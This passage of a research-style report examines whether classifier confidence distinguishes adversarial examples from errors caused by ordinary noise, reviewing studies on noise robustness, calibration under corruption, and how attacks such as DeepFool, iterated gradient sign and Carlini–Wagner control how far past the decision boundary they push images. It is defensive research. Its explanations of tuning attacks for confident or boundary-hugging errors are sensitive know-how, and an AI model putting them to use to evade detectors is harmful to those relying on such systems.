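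Ford and colleagues tested how close networks come to this limit by making 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacking every copy. All five networks were near the limit, so they could become much more robust to attacks on noisy images only by misclassifying fewer noisy images in the first place.

The theorem does not cover clean images. Suppose a classifier is right on every point within a distance of 2 from some CIFAR-10 image and wrong on every point farther away. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ moves the image about 5.5, so the classifier gets practically every noisy copy wrong, but an attacker limited to a distance of 1 cannot cause an error. If the only errors were instead in a very small region right next to the image, noise would almost never cause one, but an attack would easily succeed. The claim about clean images therefore depends on the measured fit.

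Other theorems cover clean images, but they assume that classes are evenly spread, which isn't true of real images. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put their measurements into one of these theorems, the minimum probability of an adversarial example was below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the images they measured.

### What is left for confidence to detect

Ford and colleagues remark that, in the slices they feature, the error found by the attack differs from the rest of the error set only in its closeness to the clean image. If that is true in general, adversarial examples are not a separate kind of error that confidence could identify. As in the direction view, confidence would mostly reflect how far past the boundary an image is.

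The picture from the averaging experiment shows how short that distance can be. The network classified the clean version correctly with 99.9995% confidence. At a distance of 0.12, the attack caused an error, but the network's confidence in the wrong class was only 61.4%. Moving the image another 0.07 in the same direction raised that confidence to 99%.

Salvatore and colleagues also measured the squared distance from a random image to the region where a network assigns a given class over 90% confidence. Across their 18 networks, this distance ranged from nearly zero to about 600. The squared distance between two random images is typically 512. The distances were larger for the robust networks, and slightly shorter when measured from photographs instead of random images.

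Noise errors also vary in depth, and the figures for Ford and colleagues' picture allow a rough calculation. Suppose that the boundary is flat and 0.106 away, and that confidence in the wrong class passes 99% at a distance of 0.19. Noise would then have these effects:

| $\sigma$ | Noisy images misclassified | Share of those errors made with over 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
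| 0.1 | 14% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 73% |

The first row has few errors and hardly any confident ones, as Balaban expected of his control. Mild noise produces this pattern because draws that barely cross the boundary are much more common than draws that land far past it. Stronger noise removes the pattern, although the error set hasn't changed. Anyone who compares an attack with mild noise will therefore see the confidence signature even if both cause the same kind of error. The calculation assumes that confidence depends only on distance past the boundary, and real networks may respond to heavy noise differently.

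### Easy images and excusable mistakes

One objection is that adversarial errors look much sillier than ordinary ones. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this by training a network to tell whether a drawn curve crosses itself. A program generates each drawing from a list of parameters and computes the right answer, so there are no doubtful labels and no shortage of data. The network trained on 66 million drawings and reached 98.75% accuracy.

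Kindermans and Staats also estimated how difficult each drawing was by finding the smallest change to its parameters that made the curve actually gain or lose a crossing. They guided the search with a second network, trained on a different family of curves, to avoid repeating the tested network's mistakes. A drawing that needs only a tiny change is close to the true boundary between the classes, and a person would find it hard too.

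About 6% of all drawings were within the smallest tested distance of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the drawings the network got wrong, so its ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard cases. A pixel attack with an L2 norm of 0.15 lowered accuracy to 12.86%. The drawings the network got wrong under this attack were about as far from the true boundary as drawings in general, and many had a clearly visible crossing.

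This is good evidence against the idea that adversarial errors are just ordinary test errors. It is weaker evidence against Ford and colleagues, whose claim is about errors on noisy images, because Kindermans and Staats compared the attack with errors on clean drawings. The network also got only about 1% of clean drawings wrong, while the attack made it fail on a further 86%. Anything that causes that many errors, including noise, must cause some on easy drawings.

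Kindermans and Staats's next experiment supports the link with noise. They trained a network on drawings with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.08$, and its accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%. The attacks that still worked were mostly on drawings near the true boundary. They conclude that ordinary adversarial examples lie outside the range of images a network has learned from, and that noise training extends this range to cover them.

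### Whether noise robustness brings adversarial robustness

Results on photographs are much less encouraging. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, noise training and adversarial training each made networks more robust to both noise and attacks, but noise training helped more with noise and adversarial training more with attacks. But both lowered accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast, from 85.7% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 55.3% for the adversarially trained one and to 19.4% and 18.0% for two trained on noise.

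Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. They didn't measure distances to the nearest error, so they tested a consequence of the view and not the formula itself. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's combination of strong attacks:

| Training images | Accuracy on clean images | Still right in uniform noise up to ±0.03 | Up to ±0.08 | Up to ±0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
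|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.9% | 97.6% | 76.2% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Attacked | 83.8% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly when clean. Noise training made the network considerably more robust to noise but did not help against AutoAttack. Adversarial training helped against both, and improved robustness to noise more than noise training did, but it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally also makes a network robust to noise, but that training for robustness to noise does not generally make it robust to adversarial examples.

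Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, had found the same asymmetry on part of ImageNet. They scored a network by dividing its accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones. Training on ten common distortions raised the score for Gaussian noise from 0.81 to 0.96, but raised the score under projected gradient descent only from 0.00 to 0.01. They answer yes to the question in their title because adversarial training left the average score over the ten distortions at about 0.85. But its effect varied by distortion. It raised the Gaussian noise score to between 0.91 and 0.96, as Ford and colleagues would expect, and lowered the score for contrast.

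The half-space formula can explain both the success on drawings and the failure on photographs. An attack with a norm of 0.15 is small compared with noise of $\sigma = 0.08$. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is out of the attacker's reach as long as the network gets fewer than 3% of noisy copies wrong. The usual attack on CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, is much larger. In the linear example with normally distributed weights, it moves the image about 1.4 towards the boundary. To put the boundary beyond that, a network would have to make fewer than one error in 10⁴³ draws of noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. An improvement from 97.6% to 99.1% in mild noise is far too small. The lack of adversarial robustness after noise training therefore does not refute Ford and colleagues, but it does mean that noise training is a poor defence against attacks of the usual size.

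*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry in a linear regression model. As the number of dimensions grows, the penalty for withstanding nearly all random perturbations shrinks to zero, while the penalty for withstanding the worst one does not. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes vision transformers whose accuracy on distorted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as their inner layers became narrower, while their robustness to attack stayed low. This second result is weaker evidence that the two properties are separate, because robustness to attack was already low and could not fall much further.

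Gaussian noise and adversarial attacks may disturb a network's internal activity in similar ways. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes networks with random noise injected into their internal activity. One version of the noise imitates how that activity varies when the pictures contain Gaussian noise, and another how it varies under attack. The two gave comparable protection, especially against attackers with full knowledge of the network, while noise modelled on other natural distortions protected less. However, some of the protection could come from the randomness itself, which can make a network's gradients harder to follow.

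Ford and colleagues report one clear exception to their view. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarially altered digits resisted small changes to every pixel. But in Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, it was only 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but can turn large ones into fully black or white specks. Its response to the pixels is far from linear, so the half-space formula doesn't apply.

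## Whether ordinary noise lowers confidence

The confidence signature depends on random noise lowering a classifier's confidence. Balaban predicted this effect and Hossen and colleagues assumed it, but neither measured it. Other researchers have measured it, mostly to learn whether confidence can serve as a warning that images have degraded. They found that confidence falls as noise grows on most classifiers, but more slowly than accuracy.

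### Noise of the same size as an attack

Noise matched in size to an attack causes so few errors that there is little wrong-class confidence to compare, which makes it an easy control. Some networks tolerate much larger noise. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, includes a test with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 30. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, that is nearly four times the change an attack with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ makes to each pixel.

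| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 97.82% | 97.81% |
| Swin | 97.57% | 97.57% |
| EfficientNet | 97.77% | 84.69% |
| RegNet | 97.73% | 68.35% |

The noise caused ConvNeXt to make a net one extra error per 10,000 images. Almost all its mistakes on noisy images were presumably mistakes on the clean versions too, so their average confidence would show little about the effect of noise. The same noise reduced the accuracy of MnasNet, a small network for mobile phones, to 0.66%. *HOLE* (2025) reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-10, where noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for a vision transformer and 26.5 points for a ResNet-50.

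Noise that does as much damage as the attack is a fairer control, but it makes the signature less likely to appear, because such noise usually has to be strong. In the rough calculation based on Ford and colleagues' account, strong noise pushed many images far past the decision boundary.

### Calibration error on corrupted photographs

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It contains copies of ImageNet test photographs with noise, blur, fog, compression and other corruptions, each at five severities. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 of these corruptions to ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which made 80 altered test sets for each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruptions got stronger. These are the calibration errors over the altered sets:

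| Classifier | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one ResNet-20 | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| The same, with a temperature fitted on clean images | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, average of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, one ResNet-50 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| The same, with a temperature fitted on clean images | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
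| ImageNet, average of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

If a network has 50% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.288, all from overconfidence, its average confidence is about 79%. In that case, confidence has fallen, as the signature requires, but much less than accuracy. The figures pool all 16 corruptions, only some of which are noise.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* covers 180 models and finds that calibration deteriorates more slowly under image corruption in two later designs without convolutions, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, than in earlier networks. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean photographs, but better calibrated on corrupted ones.

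Hekler and colleagues then found network designs whose calibration improved as the photographs got worse. They ran their six networks on 19 corruptions at all five severities. The calibration error of ResNet, ViT and Swin rose with every increase in severity, while that of ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT fell. Those three also lost accuracy faster than confidence, but they started out underconfident, so at first this only brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. ConvNeXt was still underconfident under severe corruption, so confident errors were rare. Averaged over the corruptions, its answers at 95% confidence were right at least about 95% of the time.

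This advantage seems to come from training, not from the designs. When Hekler and colleagues retrained four designs to classify skin lesions and then corrupted the test pictures, calibration error rose along with the error rate for all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers attribute the earlier result to extensive training on photographs similar to the test set.

The best evidence that ordinary noise lowers confidence comes from a study of malaria diagnosis. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained four networks to recognise infected blood cells and tested them with Gaussian noise from $\sigma = 0.02$ to $0.50$, blur, and random black and white pixels. They report that confidence fell faster than accuracy, and suggest using low confidence to flag images for human review. With only two classes, confidence can't fall below 50%, and guessing also gives about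 50% accuracy, so both measures had roughly the same room to fall. The skin-lesion networks showed the opposite pattern, so the result doesn't hold for all medical images.

### Vision-language models

Models such as CLIP classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) describes a test of CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, on ImageNet-C. Each model gave a list of classes that was meant to include the right one 90% of the time, so a less confident model needed a longer list. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the average list grew to between 146 and 271 classes, which means the models had become far less confident. But SigLIP's lists included the right class only 53% of the time, so its confidence had not fallen far enough.

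*CAMA* (2026) adds that Gaussian noise concentrates CLIP's predictions on CIFAR-10 pictures on a single class, and that stronger noise concentrates them more. A model can do this with low confidence on every picture, so the result doesn't show that the errors are confident. But an investigator can't treat a batch of errors that all fall in the same class as evidence of a targeted attack, since noise can also produce that pattern.

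Models that answer in words can show almost no hesitation. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked two small models to name the food in 100 photographs, with four options each. One of the tests darkened the pictures and added Gaussian noise. The last column gives the chance that a right answer from the model Qwen2-VL had a higher token probability than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

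| Brightness kept | Accuracy | Chance that a right answer had the higher probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, no noise | 99% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.96 |
| 30% | 92% | 0.92 |
| 15% | 22% | 0.62 |

Accuracy fell by 77 percentage points from the clean pictures to the darkest, with no attacker involved. The average probability of the words in the model's answers fell by 5.7 points, and the confidence rating it gave when prompted fell by 2.9 points, to 87%. Even if it had given every right answer a rating of 100%, its ratings for the wrong ones would have averaged 83%. However, the sample was small, and the darkness may have done more damage than the noise. Accuracy never fell below 87% with blur, compression, glare, tilting or loss of resolution.

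Larger models show the same tendency. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tests GPT-4V and two other commercial models of its time on noisy, blurred and compressed pictures. According to Ferdous, all three stayed overconfident throughout, and their calibration error grew with severity. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts whole channels of input instead of adding pixel noise, so it is only an indirect comparison. In its most extreme case, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while its average confidence only fell from 99.7% to 98.5%. Its wrong answers must therefore have had an average confidence of about 95% or more.

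### Pure noise

Classifiers can assign high confidence to images that contain only random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues gave pure Gaussian noise to a maxout network trained on digits, and it assigned over 50% probability to a digit on 98.35% of the images. A softmax classifier with no hidden layer did so on 59.8%, and an RBF network never did. Of the maxout network's false detections, 45.3% were 5s and none were 8s. On CIFAR-10, about half of a convolutional network's false detections were frogs.

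No camera could have produced those digit images. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the pixel values fell outside the range from black to white. The L2 norm of the noise was about 28. A valid 28-by-28 image has a norm that large only if every pixel is white.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that high confidence should be expected far from the training data. Many networks use the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that pixel space divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

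Now multiply all the values in an image $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The image moves outwards along a straight line, which can't return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and constant for that class in that region. Unless two classes have identical weights there, the gap between the top two logits grows in proportion to $\alpha$ for almost every $x$, and the confidence approaches 1. For example, if there are two classes and the gap is $0.7\alpha$, the confidence is 67% at $\alpha = 1$, 97% at $\alpha = 5$ and 99.9% at $\alpha = 10$. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, but doubling $\alpha$ restores it, so no fixed temperature solves the problem.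 By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that an RBF network's probabilities become nearly equal far from the training data.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, because pixel values can't grow without limit. They therefore measured how far uniform noise had to be scaled up before a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. After they clipped the scaled noise to valid pixel values, nearly all of the images still got more than 95% confidence. However, scaling uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the result is closer to a white rectangle than to a noisy photograph.

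Their main experiment used noise images that were within the valid range from the start. They made half by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from uniform noise, then blurred them all and stretched the contrast. The table compares average confidence on these images with confidence on clean and attacked test images:

| Training set | Clean images | Noise images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
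| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0.999 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 0.999 |

The order in every row matches what the signature's supporters would expect. But the attacks were strong ($\varepsilon$ was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for the others), and the difference between noise and clean images was often small. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images also accepted 82% of the noise images.

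Hein and colleagues removed this confidence by training the networks to give all classes equal probability on noise images, including ones that an attack had altered to raise confidence. On ordinary noise images, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its error rate on clean images did not rise. Its confidence on attacked photographs also fell, from 1.000 to 0.633, although its training had included no attacked photographs.

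Papers on overconfidence also show "fooling images", which look like static but which classifiers label with high confidence. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, started from faint noise and took 100 gradient steps to increase the probability of a chosen class. They got 100% confidence for every class, even from the networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. Because these images come from a search that uses the model's gradient, they do not show how classifiers respond to ordinary noise.

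### Unaltered photographs

Some ordinary photographs also cause confident errors. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs that people can classify but a ResNet-50 got wrong. Researchers call them natural adversarial examples, but they don't meet this report's definition of an adversarial example because nobody has altered them. Hekler and colleagues found that the calibration of ResNet, ViT and Swin became substantially worse on these photographs, while that of ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT changed little.

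In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Subramani and colleagues (2021) assembled a similar collection for object detectors, with 7,934 unaltered photographs in which leading detectors confidently misclassified objects. The average precision of one detector, EfficientDet-D7, was 74.5% lower on these photographs than on a standard test set. Lau and colleagues shuffled patches of the images and found that the detectors relied too heavily on local texture. This suggests that a detector can make a confident error without an attacker when an object happens to have the texture of something else.

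The top probability may miss such errors because it summarises many features in a single number. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that a ViT-B/16 has 768 features in its last layer before the logits, and that small changes in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave the top probability almost unchanged. They added a second score, which measures how unusual an image's features are for its predicted class. In tests on five networks, the combined score ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as the top probability did in 382 of 385 conditions. It helped most on collections of natural images such as ImageNet-A, and less on artificial corruptions such as noise.

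Researchers chose the photographs in these collections because classifiers fail on them, so the collections can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. They do show that a single confident error is not enough to infer an attack.

### Whether recalibration restores the contrast

Defenders of the signature can reply that these classifiers were badly calibrated, and that fitting a temperature first would lower the confidence of the noise errors again. This can work when an attack produces a much larger logit gap than noise does. Suppose there are two classes, and a noise error has a gap of 3 and an attack error a gap of 10. Their confidences are 95.3% and 99.995%, both above a 90% threshold. At a temperature of 2, they become 81.8% and 99.3%, and only the attack error exceeds the threshold. But if the two errors have the same gap, no temperature will separate them.

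Temperature scaling only partly improves calibration on corrupted images. In experiments by Ovadia and colleagues, a temperature fitted on clean images lowered the median calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 sets from 0.127 to 0.049, but the upper quartile was still 0.180. Averaging the predictions of ten networks worked better under strong corruption.

Recalibration can do harm when a model is underconfident. If its confidence on clean images is too low, the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises confidence everywhere, including on errors caused by noise. For EVA, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling increased calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth severity level and 0.034 at the fifth. When Ferdous applied a temperature of 0.5 to Qwen2-VL's confidence, calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean pictures but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest ones. Fitting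 the temperature on noisy images would avoid this, but it would also tune the model's confidence to noise, so a comparison with attacked images would be fair only if they got the same temperature.

The defenders can also reasonably ask whether attacks produce more confident errors than noise does when both reduce accuracy to the same level. These experiments don't answer that, even for the networks they tested. The corruption studies by Ovadia, Hekler and their colleagues included no attacks, and Hein and colleagues' noise images had no true class.

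### How often noise would pass for an attack

Calibration error does put a ceiling on how many confident errors noise can cause. In any bin of predictions, the error rate is

$$1 - \mathrm{acc} = (1 - \mathrm{conf}) + (\mathrm{conf} - \mathrm{acc})$$

Where confidence is above 0.9, the first term is less than 0.1, and the second is at most the bin's calibration gap. Summing over those bins, the share of all images that a classifier gets wrong with over 90% confidence is at most 0.1 plus the expected calibration error, provided that no bin straddles 0.9. For the corrupted test sets of Ovadia and colleagues, this gives the following ceilings:

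| Classifier | Ceiling on half of the sets | Ceiling on three quarters of the sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one ResNet-20 | 23% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, average of ten networks | 14% | 21% |
| ImageNet, one ResNet-50 | 20% | 26% |
| ImageNet, average of ten networks | 13% | 15% |

The true shares could be much lower. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on a CIFAR-10 network produced wrong answers with an average confidence of 96.6%, and must have caused confident errors on at least 57% of all the images. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but an attack that strong would stand out from most of these corruptions, most clearly on the averaged networks. On ConvNeXt, noise would cause confident errors on fewer than 10% of images if the network's underconfidence extends to its most confident answers.

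The ceilings leave out the worst quarter of the corrupted sets, where noise could be mistaken for an attack much more often. Qwen2-VL got 78% of the darkest pictures wrong, and its stated confidence in those wrong answers averaged at least 83%. An investigator who relied on the confidence signature would have concluded that someone had attacked the model.

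## Whether adversarial examples are always confident

The confidence signature also requires attacks to produce confident errors, and many don't. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where confidence is low, while one that keeps going usually ends with high confidence in the wrong class. Confidence also depends on the network, because some networks become less confident under attack.

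### Confidence on the way across the boundary

Suppose a classifier has two classes and gives an image a logit gap of 4 in favor of the true one. An attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary, and the gap shrinks at a steady rate:

| Size of the perturbation, relative to the distance to the boundary | Logit gap | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | right | 98% |
| 0.5 | 2 | right | 88% |
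| 1 | 0 | tie | 50% |
| 1.02 | −0.08 | wrong | 52% |
| 1.25 | −1 | wrong | 73% |
| 1.5 | −2 | wrong | 88% |
| 2 | −4 | wrong | 98% |

The classifier's confidence falls to 50% and then rises again as the image moves into the wrong class. If the perturbation is twice as long as the distance to the boundary, the classifier's confidence in the wrong class equals its original confidence in the right one.

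In real networks, logits change roughly linearly as an adversarial perturbation grows. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The logit of the attacker's chosen class changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so its softmax probability followed an S-shaped curve. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted all ten logits of a maxout network for one handwritten 4 as they increased the perturbation size $\varepsilon$. Each logit was a series of nearly straight segments, the wrong label persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$, and the predictions became very extreme at large values.

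How far past the decision boundary an attack must go to cause a confident error depends on the scale of the logits. With two classes, confidence in the wrong answer reaches 90% when the wrong class's logit exceeds the correct one's by 2.2. If the correct class starts 4 ahead, reaching that point takes a perturbation 55% longer than the distance to the boundary. If it starts 14.4 ahead, the median gap between the top two logits of Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 network, the perturbation needs to be only 15% longer. An attack on such a network must therefore stop very close to the boundary to cause a low-confidence error.

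With more than two classes, the top probability at the boundary is at most 50%, and it is lower if the remaining classes hold some of the probability.

### Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define an adversarial perturbation as the smallest one that changes the label, without mentioning confidence. For a linear two-class model with gap $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the smallest perturbation in L2 norm leads straight to the boundary:

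$$r = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

Deep networks are not linear, so DeepFool repeats this step. It treats the network as linear around the current image and estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class by dividing each logit gap by the norm of its gradient. It then moves the image to the nearest of these boundaries, recomputes the gradients and continues until the label changes. Because the search can end on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final perturbation by 2%. In the example above, that gives a confidence of 52%.

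"DeepFool: A Simple and Accurate Method to Fool Deep Neural Networks" compares DeepFool's perturbations with those of the fast gradient sign method, dividing the L2 norm of each perturbation by that of its image. For a LeNet on CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.030 for DeepFool and 0.13 for the sign method. For GoogLeNet, they were 0.0019 and 0.047, so the sign method's average was about 25 times as large. Part of the difference arises because the paper uses a single $\varepsilon$ for the sign method, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. Most of the images need a smaller perturbation, and the excess pushes them past the decision boundary.

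Some attacks can't aim for high confidence because the attacker sees only the predicted label. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) describes how such attacks start from an image that the model already misclassifies and then shrink its difference from the original. One such attack, HopSkipJump, repeatedly moves the image and projects it back onto the model's decision boundary. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes another, the Boundary Attack, which moves along the boundary towards the original image. It also describes LocalSearch, which uses the model's probabilities. LocalSearch changes a few pixels at a time to lower the probability of the original label, and stops when the predicted label changes.

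Adding noise to images this close to the boundary, or compressing them, often restores the right label. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tuned two attacks to keep their perturbations small, and both reduced accuracy to zero. When they then added noise to the attacked images or compressed them, accuracy recovered to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean images. As they made the attacks stronger, the range of noise levels that restored the right label narrowed and finally disappeared. One of the two attacks was projected gradient descent, so an attack's name isn't enough to determine how far past the boundary it pushes an image.

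Carlini and Wagner point out that an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, and that rounding an attacked image to these values slightly weakens the attack. According to *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025), classification near the boundary is also sensitive to variation in how a graphics processor adds numbers in parallel.

### Attacks that spend a fixed budget

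The same attack can cause both confident and unconfident errors. Projected gradient descent normally runs for a fixed number of steps with a fixed $\varepsilon$, and it continues to raise the loss after the label has changed. How far the image ends up past the boundary depends on where it started. In the linear example from the direction view, the attack shifted the gap by 7.7, which took an image with a gap of 4 to a wrong answer with 98% confidence. The same shift would take an image with a gap of 7 to −0.7, a wrong answer with 67% confidence, and an image with a gap of 10 would keep its correct label.

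*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) describes two versions of the iterated gradient sign attack that differ only in when they stop. BIM-A stops as soon as the model is wrong, while BIM-B uses all its steps, which pushes the image further into the wrong class. According to the paper, attackers mostly prefer BIM-B because it produces more confident errors, and the paper's own experiments use it.

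Tuna and colleagues applied the attack to one sample image with increasing $\varepsilon$ and measured the network's uncertainty. They ran the network repeatedly with a random selection of its units switched off, and recorded how much the outputs disagreed and the entropy of their average. Uncertainty rose with $\varepsilon$ and was close to its maximum where the model began to give the wrong label. They call this the low confidence interval. At larger $\varepsilon$ the model became more confident in the wrong class and uncertainty fell, which they call the high confidence interval. This is the same fall and recovery in confidence as in the two-class example, though they show it for only one image.

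They also tested how well entropy separates attacked images from a mixture of clean images and images with Gaussian noise of similar size. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Attack | MNIST, $\varepsilon$ = 0.12 | MNIST, $\varepsilon$ = 0.30 | CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ = 0.02 | CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
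| Iterated gradient sign | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| DeepFool | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

On MNIST, allowing larger perturbations made the two iterated attacks much harder to recognise by entropy but made little difference to DeepFool, as we would expect if DeepFool stops at the decision boundary regardless of the limit. On CIFAR-10, it made the iterated attacks easier to recognise. This may be because Tuna and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the entropy scores, which can treat unusually low entropy as a sign of attack as readily as high entropy. Their CIFAR-10 network was only 80.8% accurate, so it was probably unsure about many clean images, and adversarial images that it misclassified with near certainty would stand out. The detection scores alone don't show whether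 the attacks raised or lowered the entropy.

The loss that an attack maximises also affects how confident the classifier is in its error. Maximising cross-entropy only lowers the probability of the true class. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) instead uses an attack that maximises the probability of the most likely wrong class. The two objectives are equivalent when there are only two classes, but when there are more, only the second directly optimises for a confident error.

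### The Carlini and Wagner margin

Carlini and Wagner's attack lets the attacker choose how far past the boundary to go. For a target class $t$, it minimises the squared L2 norm of the perturbation plus a constant $c$ times

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner difference is negative once the target class has the largest logit. As the target's lead grows, $f$ keeps falling until the lead reaches the margin $\kappa$. Beyond that point $f$ is constant, so a larger perturbation would only increase the attack's objective. With $\kappa = 0$, going further past the decision boundary does not lower the objective.

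A lead of exactly $\kappa$ over the runner-up limits the confidence to a certain range. It is highest if the other classes have almost no probability, which gives $1/(1+e^{-\kappa})$. It is lowest if all the others tie with the runner-up, which gives $1/(1+(K-1)e^{-\kappa})$ for $K$ classes:

| $\kappa$ | Highest possible confidence | Lowest with 10 classes | Lowest with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
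| 0 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 96% |

Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to its default of 0 for the attacks in their main comparison. This setting does not reward confident errors. The attacks succeeded on every image they tried, with smaller perturbations than most earlier methods. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) states that the default generally gives examples close to the decision boundary, while high-confidence examples lie further away. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, adds that a slight further change may undo the misclassification when $\kappa$ is 0.

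Dziedzic and Krishnan measured how the margin affects confidence on CIFAR-10. With a margin of 0, the network's confidence in the wrong class was low. With a margin of about 10, it could reach almost 100%, but only when the attack was also very strong. Averaged across all attack strengths, confidence was highest with a margin of about 1,000. They call the results inconsistent because they had expected the largest margin to give the highest confidence throughout. A likely explanation is that $\kappa$ sets a target margin that the attack may not reach. If $c$ is small, the attack may produce a smaller margin to keep the perturbation small.

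An attacker may want a margin in case the input changes before it reaches the model. *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019) describes an attack on a model that sorts network traffic into harmless and malicious. Delays between the attacker and the victim would slightly alter the timing of the data, so the attack had to end a little past the boundary. A margin of 0.2, which corresponds to a confidence of only 55%, was considered enough. An attacker whose image must survive compression or being photographed would presumably need a larger margin.

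### Networks that lose confidence under attack

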